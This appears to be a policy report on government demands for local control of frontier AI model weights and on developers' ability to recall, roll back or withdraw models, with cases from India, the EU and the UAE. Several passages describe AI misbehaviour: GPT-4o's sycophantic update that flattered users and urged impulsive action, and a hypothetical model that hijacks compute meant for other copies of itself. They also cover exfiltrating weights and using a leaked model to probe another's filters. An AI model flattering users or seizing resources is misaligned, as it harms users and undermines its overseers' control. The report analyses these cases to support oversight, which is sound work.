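# Government demands for local control of frontier AI model weights

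## Model weights and what governments ask for under the name of sovereign AI

Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns in training. Anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. Governments increasingly want a say over where the weights of the most capable models (frontier models) are stored and who can stop those models from running. They usually call this "sovereign AI", and their requests range from a data centre in their own country to a complete copy of a model that nobody abroad can switch off.

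India's dealings with Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, illustrate this conflict. In spring 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a Claude model unusually good at finding security holes in software, and Indian officials opened talks with the company. Business Today's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos triggers call for sovereign AI infrastructure in India* (2026) reports that one official called the talks exploratory. The government wanted Claude hosted in India because, its officials argued, banks, telecom networks and critical infrastructure could not depend on AI hosted abroad. Anthropic had given them no assurance when Outlook Business published *India Wants Anthropic's AI Models To Be Hosted Locally Amid Cybersecurity Fears*. In June a US export order led Anthropic to withdraw two of its models worldwide. *India Seeks US Assurance on AI Tech Access Reliability* (2026),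 from the news agency ANI, reports that S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at India's IT ministry, then said in Washington that "we can't have abrupt cutoffs". By Krishnan's account, he was promised that trusted partners would keep their access, but that access could still be cut off from the United States.

A developer has reasons to keep its model weights under its control. As long as Claude runs only on machines that Anthropic or its contractors operate, the company can withdraw or repair a dangerous version in every country at once. It could not do that with a copy in someone else's possession. Anthropic had published no model's weights by July 2026, as Masnick (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*.

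### Weights, inference and access

A language model consists of a fairly short program and a very long list of numbers, called weights. During training, the developer's computers adjust the weights repeatedly until the program's output becomes useful. The weights then stay fixed until the developer changes them. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). At one byte per weight, that comes to 2.8 terabytes, which fits on a single hard drive. Training a frontier model takes enormous sums and a great many chips, but copying one costs little.

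Open Magazine's *The Indianisation of Anthropic* describes inference, which means running the finished model, as the process by which AI responds to queries or carries out tasks. The machines that run a model must have its weights loaded, so a model that runs in Mumbai has its weights in Mumbai, whoever owns the building. Most customers never have access to the weights. They send text to servers operated by the developer or a cloud company, and get text back, through an application programming interface (API). The developer can replace the weights, tighten a filter or refuse a customer, and the customer has no copy of the old version to use instead.

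Storing data in a country is different from running inference there, though sales language tends to blur the two. When OpenAI introduced "data residency" in India in May 2025, customers could keep their data in the country while inference still ran on servers overseas, as Outlook Business noted.

Only the developer and its contractors hold the weights of a closed-weight model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download and adapt, which is roughly the definition in *Beyond the Binary* (2026). "Open source" properly also includes the training data, the code and the licensing rights. A developer that publishes weights loses control of them, according to Khawam (2026) in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. Users can also remove the safeguards with little effort, and nobody can recall the weights.

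According to Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European open digital ecosystems*, the leading American models are closed, and Chinese models dominate among the open ones. A country that relies on models it can download gives up some capability. Woodward and Rogoyski report that when British and American government testers ran Kimi K3 through a simulated attack on a corporate network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models. The testers had switched off the American models' outer safeguards, so the comparison is with their full ability, not with what an ordinary customer gets.

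### How the phrase spread

Nvidia, which sells AI chips, did much to popularise the term "sovereign AI". In November 2023 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a conference in Paris that "every region and every country needs to build their sovereign AI". He said much the same at a summit in Dubai, and Nvidia formally launched its sovereignty initiatives in February 2024. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026), a brief from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), dates the phrase's global spread from then. It also cites an estimate that sovereign AI now brings Nvidia about $30 billion, or 14% of its revenue.

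Nvidia promotes sovereign AI as the idea that a country should own its AI development, which in practice means buying the hardware. OpenAI also uses the term, but it holds that a fully independent model is out of reach for most countries and sells them adapted access to its own. By February 2026 the Trump administration had adopted the term too. Lawfare's *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (2026) says that under the American plan, partner countries decide how to configure AI systems and what rules govern them, while the underlying chips, frontier models and cloud infrastructure remain American in origin or under American control. But many of those partners want sovereignty as a hedge against American suppliers, according to Consensus Drift's *What I Heard in Delhi About Sovereign AI*.

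European politicians tend to mean something stronger. Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, summarises their idea as national control of the models, the computing infrastructure and the data, so that no foreign government can restrict or withdraw them. Taken literally, that means self-sufficiency, which Meinhardt and colleagues consider practically impossible. They propose defining sovereignty as a state's capacity to make its own decisions about AI while remaining partly dependent on others. This definition is sensible for a policy adviser, but too loose to establish who can turn off a given model.

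### Five motives

The oldest motive is probably jurisdiction over data. Open Magazine reports that many Indian companies could not use Claude properly while the processing happened abroad, and Anthropic moved inference to India with banks, insurers and public agencies in mind. Regulators want citizens' bank records to stay under Indian law. Processing the records in India does much to ensure this, although an American operator may still receive orders from American authorities.

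Governments also worry about continuity of service, which local hosting does little to protect. If Washington orders an American developer to stop serving a country, the developer can shut down its machines in Mumbai as easily as those in Virginia. Woodward and Rogoyski describe access to frontier models as a privilege that the producing state grants and can withdraw within days, regardless of alliances. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, made the same point after the June withdrawal about infrastructure that others can unplug. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* lists legal arrangements for assured access to foreign models among governments' current sovereignty projects, but it is doubtful that such a contract would survive an export order. Woodward and Rogoyski say the businesses and government users that lost access in June had no contractual remedy.

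Governments also want models that fit local law and language. They complain that foreign models reflect foreign values and often do badly in local languages. To address this, a state needs to be able to adapt a model, but that model need not be at the frontier. The Swiss canton of Ticino took Apertus, a model that Switzerland trained from scratch, and fine-tuned it (trained it further on its own material) to translate confidential documents. The fine-tuned model does this better than Llama Scout, a model from the American company Meta, according to *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

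National security can be a reason to acquire the best model from any country or to favour domestic ones. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's minister for AI, said after the withdrawal that AI capability was now the central question for defence, which supports the first approach. India may take the second. Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models in critical sectors* (November 2026) reported that the government might ask defence and aerospace firms to prefer Indian models and avoid foreign frontier systems. A local copy of Claude would not satisfy such a rule.

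Finally, industrial policy has little to do with any particular model. On 3 June 2026, days before the withdrawal, the European Commission published a "technological sovereignty" package that aims to triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years and targets about €422 billion of investment over a decade. Nolan reports that under the proposal only around a tenth of cloud contracts would be subject to a strong European sovereignty standard, and the rest would stay open to all suppliers. A government can consider such a programme successful if it brings jobs and orders for local firms, even if the new data centres run an American model.

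### Three demands

The motives overlap, and ministers seldom separate them. For the question of who can recall a model it is better to sort by what a state actually asks for:

- In-country hosting: the model runs on machines inside the country, whoever operates them.
- A local copy: someone inside the country, other than the developer and its contractors, has a working set of the weights and can run it.
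- National control: the state has the power, by law, ownership or possession, to decide whether and how the model runs.

India now has the first without the other two. Anthropic offers inference inside the country through Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting AI models, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Announces Expansion In India, AI Agent Claude Now More Accessible*. Anthropic's *Deploy Claude confidently, wherever you are* says that customers can fix the region for both inference and storage. In August 2026 Amazon added two OpenAI models on similar terms, with requests routed only among its Indian sites, such as those in Mumbai and Hyderabad, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now supports OpenAI models in India* (2026). The machines at these sites must hold the weights while they work, but Amazon holds the weights as a supplier's contractor, and no Indian bank or ministry can take them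 away and run them. The Indian state could presumably order the machines shut down, as it could any equipment on its soil, but it has no means of keeping them running if the developer wants to stop.

Kimi K3 illustrates a copy on its own. Moonshot scheduled the full weights for publication by 27 July 2026, and from then on a private company in, say, Portugal could download them without asking its government, which might not even know. Nor does the download amount to hosting. A model of that size needs a cluster of expensive chips, and a company without one can rent machines abroad and load its copy there. (The separation is not perfect: once the company starts the model on a machine at home, hosting comes with it.)

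The best example of control without either of the others is still only a proposal. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reported that in October 2026 the British government tabled a clause that would let it regulate AI companies anywhere in the world, with broad discretion to inspect them and test their platforms. The clause would not require any weights to be stored in Britain. Powers like these help a state impose conditions on a model, but they are much less useful for keeping a model running after its developer has withdrawn it.

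Commercial offers combine the three in different proportions. OpenAI for Countries mostly provides hosting and adapted access. The large cloud companies sell a range of options, from software controls on their own machines to installations with no outside connection.

### How much of it is national

CNAS keeps the fullest count of government sovereign AI projects. Its index, first published in April 2026, covers initiatives outside the United States and China with material public investment in domestic computing, models or data. It lists one project for January 2023 and 184 projects in 67 countries by mid-2026. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* reports that more than three-fifths of the infrastructure and model projects disclose at least one foreign partner, and that four-fifths of those involve an American company. Together, these figures imply that an American company is involved in about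 half of the infrastructure and model projects in the index.

The share with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31% to 37% between April and August. This is some evidence of a turn towards home suppliers, but projects with no disclosed foreign partner can still depend on foreign technology. The entry for A.X K1, a South Korean model, lists only Korean partners, although SK Telecom trained it on Nvidia chips. About two-thirds of the models that countries build from scratch have fewer than 70 billion parameters, at most a fortieth of Kimi K3's count. The index covers public investment, so it doesn't show how many governments want a frontier developer's weights.

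Meinhardt and colleagues examined the same dependence from the sellers' side, surveying the main sovereignty offers of Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon's cloud business and OpenAI as of June 2026. They found that these offers increase domestic control over computing, data and local deployment, but often "reconfigure, rather than eliminate" dependence on the companies. For instance, a government that builds on Nvidia's full set of tools avoids relying on American cloud providers, but faces a costly rewrite of its code if it wants to use another firm's chips. Meinhardt and colleagues acknowledge that the survey is selective and relies on public announcements. Stanford HAI takes money from four of the five companies, which if anything makes the unflattering conclusion more believable.

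Neither study separates dependence that would let a foreign company or government shut off a model from dependence that would not. Of the 25 model projects in the CNAS index that disclose what they built on, 14 use Meta's Llama, so they count as dependent on America. But Llama is open-weight, and Meta cannot disable a published copy running on a ministry's own server. Chips are similar. US export controls delayed Kazakhstan's first supercomputer, but refusing further shipments does not by itself stop machines already installed. An Indian bank that uses Claude through Bedrock is in a weaker position than a Llama user or a chip owner, because people in San Francisco or Washington decide whether the model keeps running, even though the hardware is nearby.

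## What a developer needs in order to recall or modify a model

Anthropic could use the same power to cut an Indian bank off from Claude or to withdraw a faulty version before it did more harm. This power covers at least six abilities, from closing one account to deleting every copy of a model, though people tend to speak of it as one. A developer can lose some of these abilities while keeping others.

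*Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, was an early attempt to list ways to restrict or withdraw a model after deployment. It appeared not long after Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, discussed with US senators how to recall dangerous models from the market. The paper sorts the options into limits on particular users, limits on how often anyone can query the model, restrictions on features, bans on particular uses, and shutdown. It places them in a four-stage routine borrowed from cybersecurity: the developer sets triggers and fallbacks in advance, monitors the model in use, restricts it when a trigger is met, and repairs and retests it before restoring service. The routine applies only to models that a developer serves through an interface. O'Brien and colleagues thought the restrictions largely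 unenforceable for models whose weights have been published, such as Llama 2.

Some of this is now part of ordinary product terms. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern models while they run, describes several vendors with documented procedures for throttling, suspending and terminating access. Google Cloud has separate consent and revocation terms for certain models, including Claude Mythos and Fable.

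### Six acts and their conditions

To recall or modify a model, a developer needs some mix of four things: knowledge of the fault, a technical way to reach every running copy, the legal authority to act, and a substitute that people who rely on the model can use instead. The mix varies a good deal from case to case.

The mildest measure is to block one user. To do this, the developer has to know who is sending the requests, and each request has to pass an access check that the developer controls. Paying customers are easy to identify, but people who use the model through another company's app are harder to identify because the developer may see only the app's account. The developer can also block everyone except a list of approved users, such as emergency services.

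A developer can usually fix a fault that affects everyone most quickly by changing the safeguards outside the weights. These include input and output filters, monitoring, and the system prompt, the standing instructions that the developer puts before each conversation. Changing them requires no new training, but the developer's own software must sit between the user and the model, and anyone who holds the weights can run the model without that software.

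To return to an earlier version, a developer needs the old weights, machines to load them on, and a reason to think the old version lacks the fault. Replacing the weights takes longer because someone must first produce a corrected model. O'Brien and colleagues warn that a repair may take a lot of experimentation and testing, and can introduce new problems. If the developer does not run the machines, whoever holds the weights must also cooperate by installing the new file and then giving up the old one.

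Withdrawing a version means stopping it everywhere, so the developer needs an accurate list of where it runs. Deleting it also means erasing backups and unused copies. A company can erase its own disks and instruct its contractors to do the same, but it has no good way to check that nobody kept another copy.

A developer with the technical means to recall or modify a model may still hesitate if its service contracts promise a minimum uptime. O'Brien and colleagues advise writing emergency exceptions into these contracts, so that they do not give a company a reason to restore a dangerous model. They also want developers to require any partner that holds the weights to carry out the developer's corrections.

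A substitute differs slightly from the other conditions, because a developer can act without one and leave its customers to deal with the consequences. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its Galactica model after three days, before many people had come to depend on either. A bank that has built its fraud checks around a model would have more trouble. It can fall back on an older model, ordinary software or human staff only if somebody has prepared for this. *AI Debris* (2026), a paper on withdrawing AI systems, points out that work routines can continue to depend on a system after it is gone. Even a mild correction can disrupt customers' work. For example, if a developer lowers the limit on prompt length, all prompts over the new limit stop working.

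The table shows which acts remain possible under four arrangements and what is missing when an act is not possible. The entries for in-country hosting apply when the developer or its contractor still operates the machines and the local copy has no lease, meaning a permission to run that expires unless the developer renews it.

| Act | Hosted access | In-country hosting | Local copy | Open release |
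|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block one user | Possible | Possible if account records still reach the developer | Fails: no knowledge of users, no route | Fails: no knowledge of users, no route |
| Change outside safeguards | Possible | Possible | Fails: no route, and the holder can remove them | Fails: no route, and any user can remove them |
| Return to an earlier version | Possible if the developer kept it | Possible, given enough machines in the country | Substitute available, but the holder decides | Substitute available, but each holder decides |
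| Replace the weights | Possible once a corrected model exists | Possible once a corrected model exists | Substitute available, but the holder decides | Substitute available, but each holder decides |
| Withdraw a version | Possible | Possible, though the host state may dispute the authority | Fails: no route, and authority rests on a contract | Fails: the developer can only stop offering the download |
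| Delete copies | Possible for copies it and its contractors hold | Possible unless the host state seizes the machines | Fails: no route and no means of checking | Fails: no route and no list of copies |

"No route" here means that the developer cannot act alone. If there is a single local copy, the developer knows whom to contact, and a ministry that has its own reasons to fear a faulty model may well agree to stop using it. After an open release, there are too many holders to ask, and most of them are unknown. A theft has much the same result. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) treats leaked weights like published ones, in that the developer cannot decommission what others build with either.

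*Deployment Corrections* includes a hypothetical case in which people use a leaked model to devise attacks on the filters of a stronger model that another company still hosts. Nobody can withdraw the leaked model, so the second company withdraws its own and keeps it offline until it has trained its defences against a copy of the leaked one.

### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI made a small modification to GPT-4o, a model it served through ChatGPT, by reversing an update that had made the model sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

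OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company released and withdrew the update in about five days. The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Staff watched usage, internal signals and user feedback for two days, and by Sunday they could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night they changed the system prompt, which removed much of the problem. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable.

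OpenAI had everything it needed to reverse the update. It learned of the fault from user feedback, ran the model where it could change it, needed no outsider's permission, and had the previous version ready to use. Staff also used two of the acts in a sensible order, first making the quick change outside the weights and then the slower change of version. If ten governments had each held a copy of the update, OpenAI could have sent them the old weights and an explanation, but it would have had to wait for each government to make the switch.

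The case is limited evidence. The fault was in the model's manner, although OpenAI acknowledged that it raised safety concerns, including about mental health. The previous version was also only slightly older, so users lost little when OpenAI went back to it. A developer that had to withdraw a model because it could attack computer networks might have no earlier version that was both safe and good enough for its customers.

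### Why detection comes first

OpenAI did not catch the fault before release. Its automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead. It saw what was wrong only after the model was in ordinary use on a large scale. A developer that receives no usage records from a site has to rely on its own tests and whatever the site chooses to report, so it may never learn that a model needs to be recalled.

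*Deployment Corrections* describes a hypothetical emergency in which the response depends on such records throughout. To get more computing power, a model with internet access starts hijacking requests meant for other copies of itself. Users mark more and more answers as unsatisfactory. When the share passes 3%, an automatic limit restricts the model to a few essential customers. The night staff read the odd answers, notice that all of them concern biology, confirm with customers that nobody asked for this, and shut the model down without waking the chief executive. At a site that sends nothing back to the developer, the ratings would not have reached those staff.

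*Bounded Sovereignty and the Control Tax* (2026) simulated organisations that deploy models they do not own. The organisations could diagnose 79% of the simulated failures when they had complete records of inputs and outputs, and none when they had no such records.

A developer can still learn about a copy it cannot see if the same version runs on its own servers, where it can test that version and watch how customers use it. This would probably reveal most faults in the weights themselves, since both copies have the same weights. For published models, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) similarly recommends looking for patterns of abuse on comparable hosted systems and monitoring the modified versions that people host publicly, though it acknowledges that this still leaves a gap in what developers can see.

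Faults that arise at only one site are harder to deal with. A ministry might fine-tune its copy, connect it to tools the developer never tested, or turn off a filter. O'Brien and colleagues count improvements made after release as one of the two main sources of late-emerging risk, because they can give a model abilities that nobody has assessed. After such changes, the developer could have no idea what the ministry is running, even if it is confident about the version it released.

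In-country hosting can cause a milder form of the same problem. A bank that wants its customers' data to stay in India may not want to send full transcripts to San Francisco for safety checks. The developer could run its monitoring inside the country and export only alerts, but it would need an agreement with whoever operates the machines.

The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes tracing tools such as watermark patterns that developers can embed in weights, and methods for working out whether one model is a fine-tuned version of another. An investigator who already has a suspect model can use these tools to establish where it came from, but they do not alert the developer when a copy on someone else's servers begins to fail.

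### Copying a model and running it

Copying a model's weights takes minutes, so it can be finished well before detection, which can take days. The weights of Kimi K3, for example, come in 96 files, according to Notebookcheck. If each parameter takes 4 bits, or half a byte, their total size in bytes is half the number of parameters.

2.8 trillion parameters × 4 bits = 11.2 trillion bits, or 1.4 terabytes

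11.2 trillion bits ÷ 10 billion bits per second = 1,120 seconds, or about 19 minutes

The second line assumes a link of 10 gigabits per second running at full speed, which is fast for an office but ordinary for a data centre. At a tenth of that speed, the transfer takes about three hours. Either way, a copy could have been sent out of the building long before anyone noticed a fault like GPT-4o's, which OpenAI took a weekend to notice.

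Running the model is more demanding. To answer at a useful speed, a machine has to keep the weights in the fast memory of its accelerators, the specialised chips that do the calculations. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, has 80 gigabytes of this memory, so the weights alone would fill 18 H100s. Conversations need further memory, and a service with many users needs many such sets of chips. O'Brien and colleagues say that most AI deployments, particularly large ones, run on cloud companies' clusters, partly for this reason.

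A developer has little chance of recovering every hidden copy of a model's weights, but a better chance of getting the hardware that runs them shut off. Someone with a hidden copy still needs a lot of expensive hardware to run the model, and the owner of that hardware can switch it off. O'Brien and colleagues suggested that cloud companies check the identity of large customers, report how much computing each one uses, and stay in contact with law enforcement, so that they could help trace a harmful deployment and shut it down. This would work even if the weights had been published, as long as the model ran on rented machines.

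A local copy often runs on machines owned by the government or company that wanted independence from the developer. A US cloud provider has no control over a server that belongs to another country's defence ministry.

The hardware requirement is also less of an obstacle than it sounds. O'Brien and colleagues give new customers who rent more than 1,000 chips for three months as an example of those worth checking. A ministry that ran one copy of Kimi K3 on 18 H100s would use less than a fiftieth of that number. Nvidia's later B300 has 288 gigabytes of memory, so five of them can hold the weights. Controls on computing are therefore more likely to catch a service for millions of people than a small installation for a few hundred officials.

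### What the EU can order

A government can also start a recall. Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission "may request" that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict the model's supply, withdraw it or recall it, according to the current text on the Commission's *Article 93* page. A provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with such a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the Commission's *Article 101* page.

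The power has applied since 2 August 2026. The EU's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the act, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems but did not change this date. The European Commission says it prefers to begin with technical discussions and will use its formal powers if the discussions are not enough. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes withdrawal and recall as the most extreme step in a sequence that starts with demands for documents and moves on to testing the model. He also notes that the unit responsible for the riskiest models is small. If a provider offers to reduce a systemic risk before a withdrawal or recall, the Commission can make the provider's promises binding and close the matter.

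It is less clear what a recall could cover outside the provider's own servers. The act's definitions, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, explain "recall" and "withdrawal" for AI systems (products that use a model) but not for models. Withdrawing a system means preventing further supply, while recalling it means getting it back from its users, taking it out of service or disabling it. If the same meanings apply to models, which seems reasonable, a recall is meant to cover copies that customers already have.

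Article 93 applies only to the provider, however. A provider that hosts its model can comply by refusing to serve users in the EU. If a German bank holds a local copy, the provider can invoke its contract, stop sending updates and ask the bank to delete the file. But the bank is a deployer, so the Commission cannot order it to do anything under Article 93. If the provider released the weights openly, it can take down its download page, but copies already in circulation will keep working. It is uncertain whether the Commission could then fine the provider. A provider that had done everything it could would have a fair defence against a charge of negligence, though the Commission might reply that the provider gave up its ability to comply when it chose to publish the weights.

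The act also limits this power by geography and purpose. It defines making a model available as supplying it on the EU market, so a provider could probably satisfy a request to restrict or withdraw a model while continuing to serve it in India or the United States. It also excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, according to the text in ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws. Because that exclusion refers to systems and Article 93 refers to models, lawyers could dispute whether it applies to a recall. But a European defence ministry with its own copy of a frontier model would have a strong case for keeping it running after the Commission asked the developer to recall it.

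## In-country data centres that the developer still operates

OpenAI sells a mild form of sovereign AI, in which the host country gets the machines and OpenAI keeps control of the model. Its OpenAI for Countries programme, launched in May 2025, offered to help governments build data centres at home and adapt ChatGPT to their languages and public services (OpenAI, 2025). *OpenAI wants to help countries develop their own AI capabilities* (Schwartz, 2025) reports that the company's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, described OpenAI as providing the engine and the countries as providing the steering. In return, partner countries would invest in Stargate, OpenAI's project to build very large data centres, which started in Texas. OpenAI also promised to coordinate the programme with the US government.

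The programme involves fewer data centres than its publicity suggests. Meinhardt and colleagues found 18 initiatives under way in June 2026. About half involve Stargate, and one in Australia involves a separate computing investment, so roughly ten might put new machines in the host country. Six others are purely educational. OpenAI had already backed away from some of its plans.

In April 2026 OpenAI paused Stargate UK, blaming energy costs and regulation, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026). The project was to start with 8,000 AI chips and could later have grown to 31,000, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK* (2026). Six days after the pause, Microsoft agreed to rent 30,000 chips at a site in Narvik, in the Norwegian Arctic, that OpenAI had marketed as Stargate Norway. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway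 Data Center From OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI had negotiated for space there but never signed. *Has another OpenAI Stargate project hit the rocks?* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it would use computing power in Norway through Microsoft instead. OpenAI's weights may therefore still end up in Norway, on machines that Microsoft rents.

OpenAI would have been a tenant under the original Norwegian plan too. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate Norway* says the cloud company Nscale would build the site, a joint venture between Nscale and the industrial group Aker would own it, and OpenAI would be one of the first customers. A tenant can load a model onto rented machines and later delete it, so renting does not by itself weaken the developer's ability to withdraw the weights. But the landlord can enter the building, turn off the power and keep the disks.

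### The site in Abu Dhabi

The first agreement under the programme was Stargate UAE. G42, the Emirati AI company that leads the project, is close to the state. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the country's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls it. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a consortium of G42 and American partners that will build and invest in the campus. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, an entry in a directory of large AI data centres, lists G42 as the likely owner of the chips and OpenAI as their user.

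Who will operate the machines is less clear. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* lists G42, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank as partners but does not assign that job to any of them. OpenAI presumably controls the software that loads and runs its models, as it does wherever it sells ChatGPT. If so, the site counts as in-country hosting. If G42's engineers could start the model without OpenAI's approval, the UAE would effectively have a local copy, held by a company that its national security adviser controls.

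Stargate UAE is a planned one-gigawatt cluster, the first phase of a campus meant to reach five gigawatts. Its first 200 megawatts were due in 2026. In an entry updated on 18 November 2026, Epoch AI still listed the site as under construction with no running capacity, and projected 200 megawatts by 1 December and the full gigawatt by January 2028. Epoch AI's latest satellite image was a year old, so the listing means only that it had no evidence of running machines, and some could have started since the image was taken. The December estimate rests partly on a similar data centre in the emirate of Ajman, which was more than a year late.

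OpenAI says the finished site could serve people within 2,000 miles, or up to half the world's population. If it does, an Emirati decision to close the site would interrupt service in countries that have no say in that decision.

### Data residency and inference residency

OpenAI was processing requests inside the UAE before Epoch AI saw any sign that Stargate UAE was running. OpenAI's *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT*, a help page for large customers, distinguishes two promises. Data residency, which OpenAI introduced in India in 2025, covers only where conversations and files are stored. Inference residency means that the answers are also computed on chips in the region.

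OpenAI offers data residency in ten regions but inference residency in only three: the United States, Europe and the UAE. With inference residency in the UAE, the model runs on chips in the country, so a working copy of the weights must be there too. Stargate UAE was still under construction in mid-2026, so those weights were probably in another Emirati data centre.

Inference residency covers only the work of the AI chips. Login checks, request routing and usage analysis may still happen abroad. This exception helps OpenAI recall a model. If it checks logins abroad, it can refuse them there, and the chips in the UAE would then receive no requests, even with the weights still in memory.

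The arrangement also leaves OpenAI's staff with fewer records to review when something goes wrong in the UAE than they have by default in the United States. By default, OpenAI keeps logs for up to 30 days to detect abuse, and these can include customers' prompts and the model's answers. Under the late November 2026 version of its guide for API customers, OpenAI requires anyone using the UAE region to adopt one of two restricted logging options, both of which keep nearly all customer content out of those logs. European customers can choose these too, but they also have two other options under which OpenAI retains some content for safety purposes. OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw the restricted options from particular customers for particular models, for instance to investigate severe risks, and it can run automatic filters without keeping logs.

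### Older models in the UAE

OpenAI revised its help page several times in 2026, and different versions list different models for the UAE. Put in order of date, they fit together:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI offered |
|---|---|
| 5 June | Customers with UAE inference residency can use only GPT-5.2 |
| 12 June | OpenAI's release notes record that GPT-5.2 has left ChatGPT, with old conversations moved to GPT-5.5 |
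| End of August | UAE customers can still use only GPT-5.2 |
| About 21 October | UAE customers have GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna |
| 18 November | OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol through its API |
| About 24 November | UAE customers have the GPT-5.6 family in ChatGPT |

The June retirement comes from Tech Dev Notes' *Release notes update (2026-06-12)* (2026), a log of changes to ChatGPT. Users complained about the retirement in an OpenAI forum thread, *GPT-5.2 disappeared from ChatGPT without advance notice*. The August entry was probably up to date, because OpenAI had by then added several new restrictions to the same list, and Middle East AI News' *OpenAI now offers inference residency to UAE enterprise users* reported the same single model that month. The October and November entries come from later versions of the help page, in which OpenAI first replaced GPT-5.2 and then extended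 the choice to the whole GPT-5.6 family.

GPT-5.2 therefore stayed in ChatGPT for these UAE customers for between eleven and nineteen weeks after the release notes recorded its retirement. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, which copies OpenAI's announcements, says that workspaces with UAE inference residency will also keep GPT-5.6 Terra "for now" after its retirement date of 23 December.

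Location only partly explains why some customers use older models. European customers also have inference residency, yet by late November they could use GPT-6 and GPT-6.1 through the API, while the newest model that the API would process in the UAE was GPT-5.6 Luna. Something particular to the UAE probably slowed OpenAI down, such as a local shortage of suitable chips. A country with plenty of up-to-date machines need not fall behind. OpenAI also lets some customers keep old models for reasons unrelated to geography. When it retired GPT-4o, business customers could keep using it inside custom GPTs (versions of ChatGPT that users set up for a particular task) until April 2026, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

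A slow retirement also does not mean that a recall would be slow. OpenAI retired GPT-5.2 because it had newer models, and it could leave a few customers on the old one. If GPT-5.2 had turned out to be dangerous, the company could have stopped it in the UAE at once, but from June until at least the end of August it was the only model that OpenAI would run inside the country. Withdrawing it would have forced a bank in Abu Dhabi either to do without ChatGPT or to send its data abroad, which it had chosen inference residency to avoid. OpenAI would have had to weigh that disruption only for the UAE, since its other ChatGPT customers were already on GPT-5.5.

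The lag also makes faults harder to detect, because fewer people elsewhere are using the same version. After 12 June, ordinary ChatGPT users no longer sent OpenAI complaints and ratings about GPT-5.2. OpenAI could still learn of faults from API customers, who continued to use the model, but it would have been less likely to notice a change in the model's manner like the one in GPT-4o.

### National versions of ChatGPT

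Some governments want their own version of ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) sets out what the company will allow. At the time, the company was testing a version for students in Estonia that follows the local curriculum. A national version may differ in language and tone but not in the substance or balance of the facts. If a country's law requires ChatGPT to leave something out, the answer must state what kind of information is missing and why. Some limits apply in every country, including a ban on uses that enable persecution or mass surveillance.

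The UAE may test that policy. On the day OpenAI published it, Albergotti (2026) reported in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* that OpenAI and G42 were working on a version of ChatGPT for the Emirati government. It would be fluent in the local Arabic dialect and might have content restrictions. One person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would follow the monarchy's political line. That would be hard to reconcile with a rule against changing the balance of facts. The details were still under discussion, and OpenAI planned to keep offering its global version in the country.

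Repairs take more work when a model has national versions, and how much more depends on how OpenAI makes those versions. It can add instructions and filters to the standard model without changing its weights. When OpenAI replaces the model, it can keep the same instructions and check that the new model follows them. It already does something similar with custom GPTs, which it automatically moves to the nearest newer model when it retires an old one.

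Albergotti describes the UAE version as the finished base model with additional training. If the base model has weights W and the additional training changes them by D, the national version has weights W + D. When OpenAI repairs a fault in the base model, the base weights become W′. Adding D to them gives W′ + D, a model that nobody has trained or tested, because OpenAI derived D for W. This may work well enough if the repair was small. After a larger repair, OpenAI has to repeat the national training from W′, which produces a different change, D′.

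Either way, OpenAI has to test the result, because the national training might bring the fault back. If the fault were flattery, as it was with GPT-4o, further training in formal and deferential language could restore some of it. The repair might also break something the government had asked for, such as a content rule that local law requires. OpenAI's staff can test the base model once for the whole world, but they need people who know the dialect and the law to test each national version. With ten versions, the last country could wait quite a while for its repair.

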